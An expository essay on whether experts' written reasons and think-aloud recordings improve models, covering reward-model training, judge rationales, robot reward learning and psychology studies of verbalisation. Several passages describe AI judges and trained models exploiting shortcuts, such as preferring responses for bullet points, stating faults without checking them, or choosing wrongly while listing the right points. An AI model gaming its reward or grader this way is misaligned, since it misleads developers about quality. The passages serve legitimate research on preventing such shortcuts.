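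The film reviews were of similar length, so their timings allow a rough correction. Each highlight added between 12 and 35 per cent of the time needed to classify a review. At that rate, highlighting the 96,679 passages would have taken about as long as classifying 11,000 to 33,000 new reports. If accuracy rises by an equal step each time the number of reports doubles, that many new reports would have added 0.3 to 0.8 points in the first model and 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. The highlights added 0.3 points in the first and 0.4 in the second. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so neither use of the specialists' time is clearly better. Pathology may differ from film reviewing, and only a timed experiment with pathologists could settle the question.

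Model-written rationales take none of the expert's time beyond her labels, so even the 0.3 points that Shi and colleagues gained could be worthwhile for a developer who wants only better verdicts. For that developer, an expert's own rationale is worth collecting only if it helps more than both the extra labels she could have provided in the same time and a rationale written by a model.

### Swapping the explanations

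A model may also benefit from explanations without learning anything from their content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes. Some training examples gave only the path, while others first listed the steps a standard search algorithm had taken to find it. The models trained with the steps did better. The researchers then paired each maze with the steps from a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched steps did about as well as those trained on the correct ones, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

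An algorithm wrote those steps, and a radiologist's reasons might contain more that a model could use. A developer can test this by running the same control on her rationales. One model would learn from films and verdicts, a second from films, verdicts and the matching rationales, and a third from the same material as the second, but with the rationales shuffled among films that have the same verdict. The film of the man with the cough might then be paired with a rationale about fluid at the base of the left lung. If the third model does as well as the second, matching her reasons to the particular film did not improve the second model's verdicts. Any gain over the first model may come from learning what reasons for a scan generally look like, or from having more text to produce.

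Conversely, a model can learn to state good reasons without its verdicts improving. Hase and Bansal found it surprising, and possibly concerning, that models in several earlier studies had learned to write coherent explanations with no effect on their task performance.

A model's good verdicts may rest on grounds that an expert would reject. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, trained a model only on the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. It predicted reasonably well whether the court had found a violation, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then used two techniques to pick out the words its predictions depended on, and asked a legal expert whether those words supported the outcome and were sufficient to reach it. The words failed on both counts in nine of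 the ten cases for one technique and in seven for the other. The sample is small, and the techniques may be partly responsible for the failures, since many of the words they picked out were fragments such as "stated that, based".

If such a model also generated written reasons, its grounds would be easier to read, but they might have as little connection to its predictions as the shoppers' remarks about knit had to their choice of stockings. A developer can check the stated grounds more directly by deleting them from the case, as Zaidan and colleagues deleted highlighted phrases, or by changing them. If the model's stated reason for finding a violation is that the applicant waited nine years for a trial, the developer can change nine years to nine months and see whether the prediction changes.

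## Teaching automated judges the reasons for a preference

A reward model is also a judge, since its judgements determine which outputs another model is trained to produce. In the recipe Lambert describes, it returns only a number, so nobody can read its reasons. A generative reward model instead reads a request and two responses, writes its reasons, and then names the better response. A developer can compare those reasons with an expert's and reward the judge for matching them.

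Developers normally reward an automated judge only for its choice. Suppose an expert has marked response B as the better one. The judge writes eight judgements of the pair, and each earns 1 if it ends in B and 0 if it ends in A. Training then makes every judgement that scored above the group's average more likely, along with all the text in it. If five end in B, all five get the same boost, even if the judge found a factual error in A in one of them and wrote only that B was "more detailed" in the other four. Training therefore favours careful reasons only if they lead to the right choice more often than careless ones do.

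### Counting the experts' points

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well automated judges' reasons match people's, and then trained judges to match them better. The team, from Fudan University and the technology company Alibaba, started from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which experts compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. They took 1,000 pairs from general conversation, computer code, science and multilingual tasks, and had the language model GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points. They instructed GPT-5 to keep only specific faults, and it dropped vague remarks such as "perfectly helpful", merged repetitions, and ignored statements that contradicted each other. Each pair ended up with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

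The judge lists its own reasons, five at most, before it chooses. Another language model then gives each of the experts' points a score from 0 to 1, according to how fully one of the judge's reasons makes the same point. A remark such as "B is clearer" should score 0. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one point, so a single sweeping reason can't cover the whole list. For one pair,

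rationale consistency = total of the matched scores / number of expert points

and the judge's overall figure is the average over all pairs.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, built on the idea that playing in advance relieves stress, with a limit of 100. Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three, under a heading that promises ads of fewer than 100 characters. The experts preferred B and made four points:

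- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3-mini and o3 both choose B. o3-mini's reasons include that B presents its ads as "Under 100 Characters" while A doesn't mention a character count, and that B labels its options clearly. It recovers none of the four points. According to o3, at least two of A's slogans run to 110 or 120 characters, A never mentions Tips, and B is better even though it leaves out "in advance". o3 recovers three of the four points, missing only the hashtags.

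o3-mini went by the heading, which is a shortcut like the white square on the X-rays. A response with the same heading and slogans of 150 characters would satisfy its reason just as well.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best recovered only about 40 per cent of the experts' points. o3 and o3-mini matched the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini recovered little more than half as many points as o3. The 40 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many points another expert would recover. The experts' lists of points can combine comments from three evaluators, any one of whom might have missed some of them, and a judge gets no credit for a real fault that no evaluator mentioned. The ranking of the models is more dependable, since it stayed much the same on 207 pairs of creative texts annotated by a different group.

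### Multiplying the two scores

To train a judge, Wang and colleagues multiplied a score for its reasons by a score for its verdict:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 for the experts' choice and 0 otherwise. The rationale score gives more credit for matching reasons near the top of the judge's list. Suppose the experts made four points, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them. At those places in the list, the share of reasons so far that match is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the rationale score is

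(1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 ≈ 0.60

If the same three matches had come third, fourth and fifth, the score would have been 0.36. Extra reasons at the end of the list do not lower the score, and the researchers did not limit the list's length during training, so the five-reason limit in the tests is a useful check.

With a rationale score of 0.60, the judge earns 0.60 for the right verdict and nothing for the wrong one. It also earns nothing for a right verdict if none of its reasons match the experts'. Adding the scores instead, with reasons weighted at 80 per cent and the verdict at 20, would give 0.48 to a judgement with the same reasons and the wrong verdict, but 0.20 to a right verdict with no matching reasons. A judge could then score well by listing the experts' points and choosing the response they rejected.

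Wang and colleagues tried this version. The judge was slightly more accurate on average than with multiplication (85.5 against 84.6 per cent), but its reasons contradicted its verdict far more often (16.5 against 0.9 per cent of cases). Rewarding the reasons alone also led to contradictions, in 7.8 per cent of cases, because nothing in the reward tied the choice to the reasons. Multiplication makes the two agree almost always, though a judge could still choose B first and then write reasons to fit.

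For the main comparison, the researchers trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, as judges and varied only the reward. They tested the judges on RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge can spot subtle faults without being swayed by style, and on JudgeBench, which focuses on hard knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Judge and test | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward |
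|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| 14 billion parameters, average | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| 30 billion parameters, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| 30 billion parameters, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| 30 billion parameters, average | 80.3% | 84.6% |

During training, the judges agreed with the experts' choices almost equally often under the two rewards. The difference appeared only on the two benchmarks, as one would expect if the verdict-only judges had learned shortcuts.

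The judges' reasons show the same pattern. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 0.25 before training, 0.21 after verdict-only training and 0.37 after training with the combined reward. About 94 per cent of the untrained model's reasons cited specific evidence, such as where in the response an error occurred. That share fell to 45 per cent after verdict-only training and rose to 99 per cent with the combined reward. After verdict-only training, the reasons without specific evidence were mostly remarks such as "the code has a logical error", which didn't identify where the error was, or "Response B is more detailed". Wang and colleagues think that easier cues replace careful checking because checking takes effort and adds little to a reward for verdicts.

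On the creative texts, the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, which may be chance. Verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17, so in this unfamiliar field the combined reward mainly prevented a decline. Much of the gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning what its annotators tend to write and which of their remarks GPT-5 keeps. But accuracy also rose on two benchmarks from other sources, so the judge must have learned something more general too, perhaps to look for a specific fault before choosing.

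The researchers then used each of the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train a model to write responses. On the Arena Hard benchmark, the model trained by the combined-reward judge scored 69.1 per cent for creative writing, against 62.0 per cent for the one trained by the verdict-only judge. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1 per cent, with overlapping margins of error.

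These results don't show how experts should spend their time, because both judges learned from the same pairs and the verdict-only judge got no extra verdicts to make up for the missing reasons. A rival judge trained on more than a million preference and reasoning examples from elsewhere averaged 83.4 per cent on the two benchmarks, slightly below the larger combined-reward judge's 84.6. This comparison is only weak evidence on the question, partly because the two judges started from different models.

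### How wrong reasons spoil training

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that how a judge reaches its verdicts can matter a good deal when the judge is used to train another model. They compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They used each one to train a copy of the same smaller model. For every request, the smaller model wrote a response, and the judge compared it with a response that another model had written in advance. The smaller model received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 if not.

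Both copies earned more and more reward. The copy that Qwen3-14B trained also kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and conversation, while the copy that RRM-32B trained got worse. Lai and colleagues call this decline a pronounced collapse, but the averages they plot lie between about 54 and 59 points out of 100, so the drop was a few points.

They traced the difference to the judges' reasons. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list. Response B talks about the amygdala, a part of the brain, and recommends more practice. A judge that prefers A for its bullet points is right for the wrong reason. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that were reached this way.

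| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A judge that relies on bullet points can score well on a benchmark where good responses often have them. But a model that learns from this judge can add bullet points without improving anything else. Training therefore produces responses in which bullet points no longer indicate quality, and the judge rewards them.

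Two judges are too few to show that their reasons caused the difference, since they also differ in size and earlier training. Lai and colleagues extended the comparison to seven judges. Depending on the benchmark, the share of a judge's verdicts that were right for matching reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the results of the models trained using that judge, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of measuring reasons. The seven judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73 to 76 per cent, which is too little variation to predict much, and six of the seven were versions of two Qwen3 models.

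The reference reasons in this study were also only partly human. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference contain preferences without explanations, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reasons after seeing which response was preferred. For HelpSteer3, it merged several people's comments into one account. Gemini also assessed whether each judge's reasons matched the reference, and when the researchers tested it as a judge, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. People who checked 53 of its matching decisions mostly agreed with them, but this check didn't test whether the references for RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference reflected the reasons people had for their preferences. RRM-32B did worse than the other judge on HelpSteer3 too, where the references came from human comments, so the contrast between the two judges doesn't depend entirely on Gemini's own explanations.

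Lai and colleagues then trained judges with a reward of 1 only when the verdict was right and the reasons matched the reference. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent but also raised the rate of wrong reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. The stricter reward raised accuracy to 76.3 per cent and cut the rate of wrong reasons to 29.2 per cent. They then used the judges to train a smaller model, whose average score rose from 53.9 to 59.4 with the verdict-only judge and to 61.7 with the stricter one. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the smaller model scored 57.6 and 59.7 respectively. It scored 58.1 when the 8-billion-parameter judge had no judge training, so verdict-only training had made that judge slightly less effective at training the smaller model.

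*Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no reference reasons. Its method checks whether a judge's reasons are valid and support the verdict. When several judgements reach the same correct verdict, it trains the judge to prefer the better-justified ones. The resulting judges beat strong alternatives and were less affected by the order of the two responses. Accuracy, counting only verdicts that were correct in both orders, rose by up to 14.8 points. Training for sound reasons can therefore improve a judge without any expert's explanation, so developers who collect experts' reasons need to show that these add a further improvement.

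### Reasons that pick out a feature

Earlier work gave reasons directly to the model that writes responses, with no separate judge. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model explain why the preferred response in each pair was better. They then added a loss term for the explanation to the usual one for the preference, much like the loss that combines a label and a rationale. On one collection, the model trained with reasons beat the starting model in about 60 per cent of comparisons after 3,000 pairs, while training without reasons took about 9,000 pairs to reach the same rate. The reasons may have mainly taught brevity, since they often praised conciseness and the resulting responses were less than a fifth as long.

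The explanations helped only when each was matched to the pair it explained. When Just and colleagues shuffled them, the resulting model won fewer than 1 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on the correct ones. Reversing the explanations' meaning also did harm, and the resulting model won 10 per cent of comparisons and lost 87 per cent. The maze models, by contrast, did about as well with mismatched steps as with correct ones.

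Models learned faster from general reasons, such as clarity or directness, than from detailed ones, probably because general reasons apply to many pairs. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 would have discarded many of these general remarks. The two results are compatible, because a model that writes responses can apply "be concise" to its next response, whereas a judge has to identify what is wrong with the two responses it is comparing.

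A reason can teach a learner more if the training method uses it to separate one feature from another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for robots, called ReCouPLe. Suppose a person always prefers a robot arm to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. Either size or colour could explain these preferences, and a reward model that learned colour would later choose a small red box over a large blue one. The person can prevent this by adding "because the box is larger", provided the model uses the remark.

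ReCouPLe represents each movement of the arm as a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. It represents the stated reason as another arrow, and splits the movement's score into two parts:

score = part along the reason + part at right angles to it

The first part has to account for the preference using the same formula that converts a difference in scores into a probability. In the stricter version of the method, training also penalises any difference between the two movements in the second part.

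Suppose picking up the large red box scores 0.2 along the reason and 1.8 at right angles to it, while picking up the small blue box scores 0.1 on each. The totals are 2.0 and 0.2, so an ordinary reward model would give the person's choice a probability of 0.86 and need little correction, even though most of the difference has nothing to do with the stated reason. ReCouPLe counts only the difference of 0.1 along the reason towards the preference. The probability is then 0.52, which leads to a large correction, and the difference of 1.7 in the other part adds a further penalty.

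Hwang and colleagues tested the method in simulation with red and blue cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, and the test swapped the colours. Without reasons, a model trained on both tasks predicted the right preference 60 per cent of the time for picking and 82 per cent for placing. With ReCouPLe, it reached 82 and 94 per cent. A simpler method that used the same reasons as an extra scoring exercise got 62 and 80 per cent, so the reasons helped only when a method used them to separate the features. In a version with four tasks, ReCouPLe did worse on one task than the model without reasons.

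Adding more preferences without reasons barely helped, as one would expect when two cues always occur together. Giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs was enough to reach 78 per cent accuracy in picking. An expert might therefore need to explain only some of her choices.

The words "the cube is larger" only label the cue, as "nodule" does in a radiologist's reports. If the model were trained only on the picking task, it could meet every requirement by encoding redness along the direction of the reason. The placing task makes this much harder because it pairs the same words with a blue cube.

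A program supplied all the preferences and reasons in these tests, and in the cube tasks it always gave the same true reason. Real experts' reasons vary from case to case and are sometimes wrong. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or costly to obtain, and suggest asking for them only where they are likely to help most.

### Stating a fault without finding it

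The cube experiment at least tests whether the learner's verdict follows size. Wang and colleagues reward a judge for stating the experts' points, which it may be able to do without finding the faults they describe. For example, when a request sets a length limit, a judge could state that the losing response breaks it without checking the length. If responses often break such limits, that statement will often match the experts' points and earn credit.

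The model that does the matching can't catch this, because it is given only the two lists of points, not the responses. It can also accept loose matches. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to stop a programming tool from adding certain lines. The experts' complaint about response B is that it fails to mention that the option it recommends is not officially documented. The trained judge's complaint is that B made up an option that doesn't exist. This counts as a match, although only the second complaint would make the advice useless. The checker in Lai and colleagues' study is also given the responses, but its task is still to compare a judge's reasons with the reference.

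As with lists of noticed features, a developer can compare the judge's reasons for one pair with the experts' points about other pairs with similar requests. If the reasons match those points nearly as well as they match the experts' points about the original pair, the judge has learned what experts usually complain about.

Editing a response gives a more direct test. Without their hashtags, response A's four slogans for Tips are all under 100 characters (the longest has 95). If the hashtags were removed, a judge that had counted the characters would drop its complaint about length, while one that had guessed would probably repeat it.

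*SPEECHCRITIC* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier tests of this kind, which altered recordings in controlled ways, the reasons given by automated speech judges rarely mentioned the alteration that had changed their verdict. The paper's own judge compares two recordings of a Japanese sentence with an English original. It picks the better recording overall, compares the two on five aspects, including emotion, timing and pronunciation, and cites evidence from the audio.

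Their results complicate the claim that training a judge only on verdicts ruins its reasons. They first trained the judge on verdicts and reasons that a language model had written, then rewarded it only for its verdicts, both overall and on separate aspects. Listeners compared the reasons it gave before and after this second stage. In 28 comparisons, they found the later reasons better supported by the recordings 11 times and the earlier ones once, and saw no real difference in the other 16. Perhaps rewarding verdicts on separate aspects made the judge draw more closely on the recordings. In a single run, adding written reasons to the first round of training made no difference to overall accuracy, which was 70.7 per cent with or without them. A language model wrote those reasons too, so this result is weak evidence about what an expert's reasons would have added.

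Huo and colleagues also found that listeners can prefer the reasons given by a judge that does its main task less well. They trained one judge to imitate a large general model that had never been trained for the task, and another to imitate a smaller model that had. The first picked the overall winner slightly more often, in 73.8 per cent of cases against 71.7. But it was worse at the main task, comparing the recordings on each aspect, where it scored 44.6 against 52.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Listeners still preferred its reasons 15 times and the other judge's five times, with five ties. Its reasons were about 50 per cent longer, and listeners often praised their evidence. The preference appeared mainly where both judges had picked the wrong winner or at least one verdict on an aspect was wrong.

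The listeners had heard the recordings, so they could check what the reasons said. But there were only 25 of these comparisons, and when the researchers repeated some of the study's comparisons, the overall preferences agreed just 27 per cent of the time, no better than choosing at random among the three possible answers. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the forecasting study, where readers favoured long rationales. Matching a judge's reasons to points that experts wrote beforehand avoids this problem, because the judge gets no extra credit for polished writing.

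## Thinking aloud while judging

These automated judges were trained on comments that experts wrote after choosing a response, when they already knew which choice they had to defend. A think-aloud recording is made while the expert is still deciding, so it may include doubts and wrong turns that she would leave out of a written reason. But talking might also change how she judges, in which case the recording would describe a judgement she would not have made in silence.

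### What speaking demands of the speaker

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that whether talking interferes with a task depends on what a person has to do in order to talk. According to the paper, people can report only what they are attending to, which at any moment is a few items in short-term memory.

Some of those items are already words or numbers. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can say "three fifteen" when she gets to 315, with almost no effort. Other items are images, such as a grey patch, and the speaker has to find words for them ("something up here"), which takes a little effort. In both cases, people say only what they already had in mind.

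Explaining a judgement takes more work than thinking aloud. A radiologist who is asked why she is looking at the top of the lung has to give a reason, and she may not have been thinking of one. Telling people to report only one kind of thing also adds work. Drivers who must call out every hazard, for example, have to keep checking whether what they see counts as one.

Ericsson and Simon therefore predicted that merely voicing their thoughts may slow people down a little but won't change their thinking, whereas explaining their thoughts will.

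The same account explains why a radiologist who recognises a nodule at once can say little about how she did it. Recognition can take as little as a twentieth of a second, and its intermediate steps never enter short-term memory. Similarly, an adult who adds 3 and 4 can say "seven" but can't say how she got there. With practice, more of a skill becomes automatic in this way, so a recording of an expert thinking aloud is likely to miss the parts of her work that she has practised most.

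In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) report that top performers who think aloud can be heard planning, evaluating and comparing alternatives. Chess masters, for instance, have thought aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. They may recognise a promising move too quickly to talk about it, but checking the move takes long enough for them to describe what they are doing.

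### An instruction and a transcript

A proper instruction keeps the expert's attention on the task and asks for her thoughts, not for an account of them. For the radiologist, it could read:

> Read this film as you would on an ordinary day. While you read, say out loud whatever passes through your mind. You don't need to explain anything or speak in full sentences.

Asking the expert to "tell me where you're looking and why" would be a poor substitute. People don't normally attend to where they are looking, so she would have to monitor her own gaze as well as the film.

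Since most people are used to explaining themselves to a listener, Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36. A person might say "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," "seven twenty". Anyone who knows long multiplication can reconstruct the method from these fragments. Six fours are 24, so the speaker carries the 2. Six twos plus 2 make 14, which gives 144. Thirty times 24 is 720, and the last step is to add the two results. This works because the listener knows in advance which sequences of steps lead to the answer. Ericsson and Simon advise researchers to work out those sequences before they analyse a recording, which is much harder to do for a chest X-ray.

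Suppose the radiologist thinks aloud over the film of the man with the cough:

> Sixty-three, cough, six weeks. Heart's fine… bases fine… something up here on the right… rib end? No, too high… other side… no, nothing. Old film? No. Hm. Don't like it. CT.

Her written rationale for the same film was "Ill-defined 1 cm opacity at the right apex, no counterpart on the left. CT advised."

The transcript includes a possibility that she considered and dropped. A trainee who mistook the patch for rib would learn from "rib end? No, too high" exactly where he went wrong, which the rationale doesn't cover. He would also learn that she looked for an earlier film to compare. But only the rationale gives the patch's size and mentions its blurred edge. As she was perceiving the patch, she said "something up here" and "don't like it", and neither phrase names a cue. A learner can't tell where "here" is unless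 someone also recorded her gaze.

### Whether talking changes the result

For plain thinking aloud, the prediction has held up well. Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies in 2011 and found no evidence that a prompt to think aloud changes behaviour, according to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). However, Ericsson was testing his own theory, and some individual experiments had found that thinking aloud altered performance. An average effect near zero could also include some tasks where talking helps and others where it hurts.

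Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a large test, in which people recruited online played the Game of 24, combining four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 players to say everything that went through their minds and had another 60 play in silence. On the same problems, the talkers found a solution in 49 per cent of attempts and the silent players in 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The talkers were also slower, averaging 125 seconds against 118, and this difference was less likely to be due to chance. Each attempt had a three-minute limit, so the talkers may have missed some solutions only because they were slower.

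The problems that were hard for silent players were also hard for talkers. Success rates across problems correlated 0.79 between silent players and talkers, which is not reliably different from the 0.83 correlation between two groups of talkers. So talking seems to have slowed people down without changing how they went about the task. With only 60 silent players, the study could have missed a small change.

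In their later review, Ericsson and Simon found that explaining does change performance, mostly for the better. They think people who have to explain themselves choose more orderly methods because those are easier to put into words. In one experiment they describe, students prompted to explain material to themselves remembered and understood it better than a control group.

A radiologist who must explain each step may read the film more carefully than usual and reach a better verdict, but the recording then shows a method she doesn't use on an ordinary shift. That may suit a developer who wants sound verdicts with clear reasons. A developer trying to learn how she actually reads films would do better to ask her only to think aloud, without explaining her steps.

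### Describing a face and then failing to recognise it

In some experiments, putting an experience into words has made people worse at a task. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. The people who described him were less likely to pick him out of a line-up of eight faces. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing.

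Later studies found smaller effects, so dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and line-up (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014, *Registered Replication Report*). Participants had five minutes to describe the robber, including "all of his different facial features". The organisers accidentally put the tasks in the wrong order, then ran a second round in the order they had meant to copy.

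| What followed the video | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications after describing | Change in the comparable 1990 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 20-minute puzzle, line-up | 31 | −4 points | −22 points (with a 10-minute gap) |
| 20-minute puzzle, description, line-up | 22 | −16 points | −25 points |

The effect is therefore real, and large when witnesses describe the robber late and see the line-up immediately afterwards. In the second round, all 22 laboratories found a difference in the same direction. The two rounds don't show which delay matters, because moving the puzzle changed both the time from seeing the robber to describing him and the time from describing him to the line-up.

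It is also uncertain whether describing the face damaged anyone's memory of it. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) points out that people in the new experiments who described the robber were more likely to say he wasn't in the line-up, but no more likely to pick the wrong man. Perhaps describing him only made them more cautious, which could only lower their scores because he was in every line-up. Alogna and colleagues suggest also using line-ups without him. People who describe him should do better on those than people who don't if they are merely more cautious, but not if their memory is distorted.

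The result doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon. People watching a robbery don't spend five minutes going through a man's features one by one, so the instruction made participants produce thoughts they would not otherwise have had. Participants also wrote from memory. The task is more like writing a detailed rationale than thinking aloud.

### Who is at risk

Verbal overshadowing seems to affect people who can see, hear or taste more than they can describe. Fallshore and Schooler (1995), in *Verbal vulnerability of perceptual expertise*, found that describing a face impaired white participants' recognition of white faces, with which they had more experience, but not of African American faces.

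In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) tested the idea on 107 adults who differed in both kinds of skill. The novices seldom drank red wine. The intermediate group drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training, and the experts were wine professionals or had taken several courses. Everyone tasted a red wine and spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. They then tasted four wines and rated how sure they were that each was the one they had tried before.

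Describing the wine made only the intermediate group worse at recognising it. The experts did equally well either way, and the novices did slightly better after describing it, though that may have been chance. Intermediate drinkers who didn't describe the wine did about as well as the experts. They could taste the differences but couldn't name them, and Melcher and Schooler think that writing made them rely on their limited vocabulary instead of their sense of taste. The groups were small (25 experts, split between the two tasks), and the effect disappeared when participants repeated the exercise with a second set of wines.

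A radiologist is more like the wine expert, since she learned words for what she sees during her training. Unlike the witnesses to the robbery, she can also look again at what she is describing. The risk is greater for someone who learned by handling cases and never had to teach, such as a dealer who can spot a forged signature but can't describe what gives it away. His descriptions may be poor, and asking for them may also make his next verdicts worse. Melcher and Schooler mention an experiment in which describing one face made people worse at recognising other faces they had not described. A cautious developer would collect the dealer's verdicts on the whole batch before asking for any descriptions.

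### What a verdict can't distinguish

Recordings are worth collecting if they distinguish between people who give the same verdict. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) reports on 201 people who thought aloud during a test of reflection, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. For example, a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now second, but many people's first thought is "first". Most of those who answered correctly did reflect, but some did not, although researchers usually assume that anyone who answers correctly stopped to reflect.

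The Game of 24 recordings also show different kinds of failure. Players solved 20 per cent of the problems that require division, against 59 per cent of the rest. Of the players who failed on the division problems, 47 per cent never tried dividing in the recordings. The others tried it but didn't find the answer. Both groups' answers count as wrong, but a teacher would remind the first group to try division and give the second group more practice with it. Some players may have considered division without saying so, which would make 47 per cent an overestimate.

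### Modelling a person from choices and speech

Different ways of choosing can lead to the same choices. Suppose a man prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45. He may refuse any gamble that could leave him with nothing. Or he may weigh chances against amounts but feel that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If the value of a sum to him is its square root, the guaranteed $30 is worth 5.48 and the gamble 0.8 × 6.71 = 5.37, so he takes the guaranteed money. Offering him a 99 per cent chance of $60 against the same $30 would distinguish the two explanations, because he would take the gamble only under the second. Without that test, his choice fits both. But if he says "I just don't want to go home with nothing", a listener has good reason to prefer the first.

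Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether a language model could use such remarks. Their data came from 72 people who each made 19 choices between two risky options and explained their reasoning aloud before each choice. For each person, the model wrote short programs that took the details of the two options and predicted which one the person would choose. It repeatedly tried to improve on the best program so far. In one condition the model had only the person's choices to work from, and in the other it also had what the person had said.

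The researchers kept ten of each person's choices out of the material that the language model saw, and scored the programs on those. A finished program needs no speech to make a prediction, so the person doesn't have to think aloud over new cases. The score was the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable values in the program, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability the program gave to the person's actual choices. A lower score is better. With ten choices, an extra adjustable value lowers the score only if it makes the person's choices more than about 3.2 times as probable. The researchers ran the whole search ten times for each person in each condition and kept the best result.

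Adding the recordings improved the score for 43 of the 72 people (59.7 per cent). If the recordings made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. But the average improvement, which takes account of how much each person's score changed, was too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001).

The search used the programs' scores on the ten choices to decide which program to build on and which of the ten runs to keep, so the choices were not a completely fresh test. This was true in both conditions, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but both sets of programs would probably predict new choices less well.

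Xie and colleagues also sorted the best programs into families by how they were built. Some transformed the gains, losses and probabilities and combined them within each option before comparing the options. Others calculated a value for each option and worked directly with the difference. A third family applied rules, such as treating a choice differently if it involved a loss. For 69.4 per cent of people, the program found with the recordings belonged to a different family from the one found without them. The most common change was from comparing values directly to combining everything within each option first.

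Xie and colleagues conclude that speech helps to identify mechanisms that choices alone can't reveal. If so, recordings could show which of two cues a person uses when the cues always occur together, as the statement "I go by cue 6" does. But the figure of 69.4 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because two searches for the same person would disagree 67 per cent of the time if each search picked one of the three families at random, with equal chances. The study doesn't report how often the family changes when the search is repeated on the same choices, so the result could mean either that speech corrected the programs or that 19 choices are too few to identify a family, with or without speech. Giving the language model another person's recordings would also be a useful check.

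The improvement in scores is the better-supported result, but it comes from ordinary people choosing between gambles, where every relevant fact was already stated in words and numbers. A radiologist's choices depend on features that nobody has listed for the program, and her remarks about them may be as vague as "something up here".

### Transcribing thousands of recordings

Researchers used to study only a few think-aloud recordings at a time because someone had to transcribe each one and work out its steps. Wurgaft and colleagues instead used speech-recognition software to transcribe the players' speech and a language model to turn each transcript into a diagram of the player's search. If the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and a player says "eight over eight, one… seven minus one, six… times four", the diagram goes from {4, 7, 8, 8} to {1, 4, 7}, then to {4, 6}, then to {24}. If she had first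 tried seven times four and given up, that attempt would appear as a separate branch.

Two of the researchers also drew diagrams for 50 attempts by hand. Agreement was lower between the best language models and the researchers than between the two researchers, though the models' diagrams usually looked sensible. Coding the 50 attempts took a person more than eight hours. At that pace, all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, coded them in under two hours for $74.

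Getting people to say something useful was harder. A voice detector prompted players who fell silent, but the researchers still discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the problem. Radiologists hired by a developer to think aloud may be more forthcoming, but they also recognise more at a glance.

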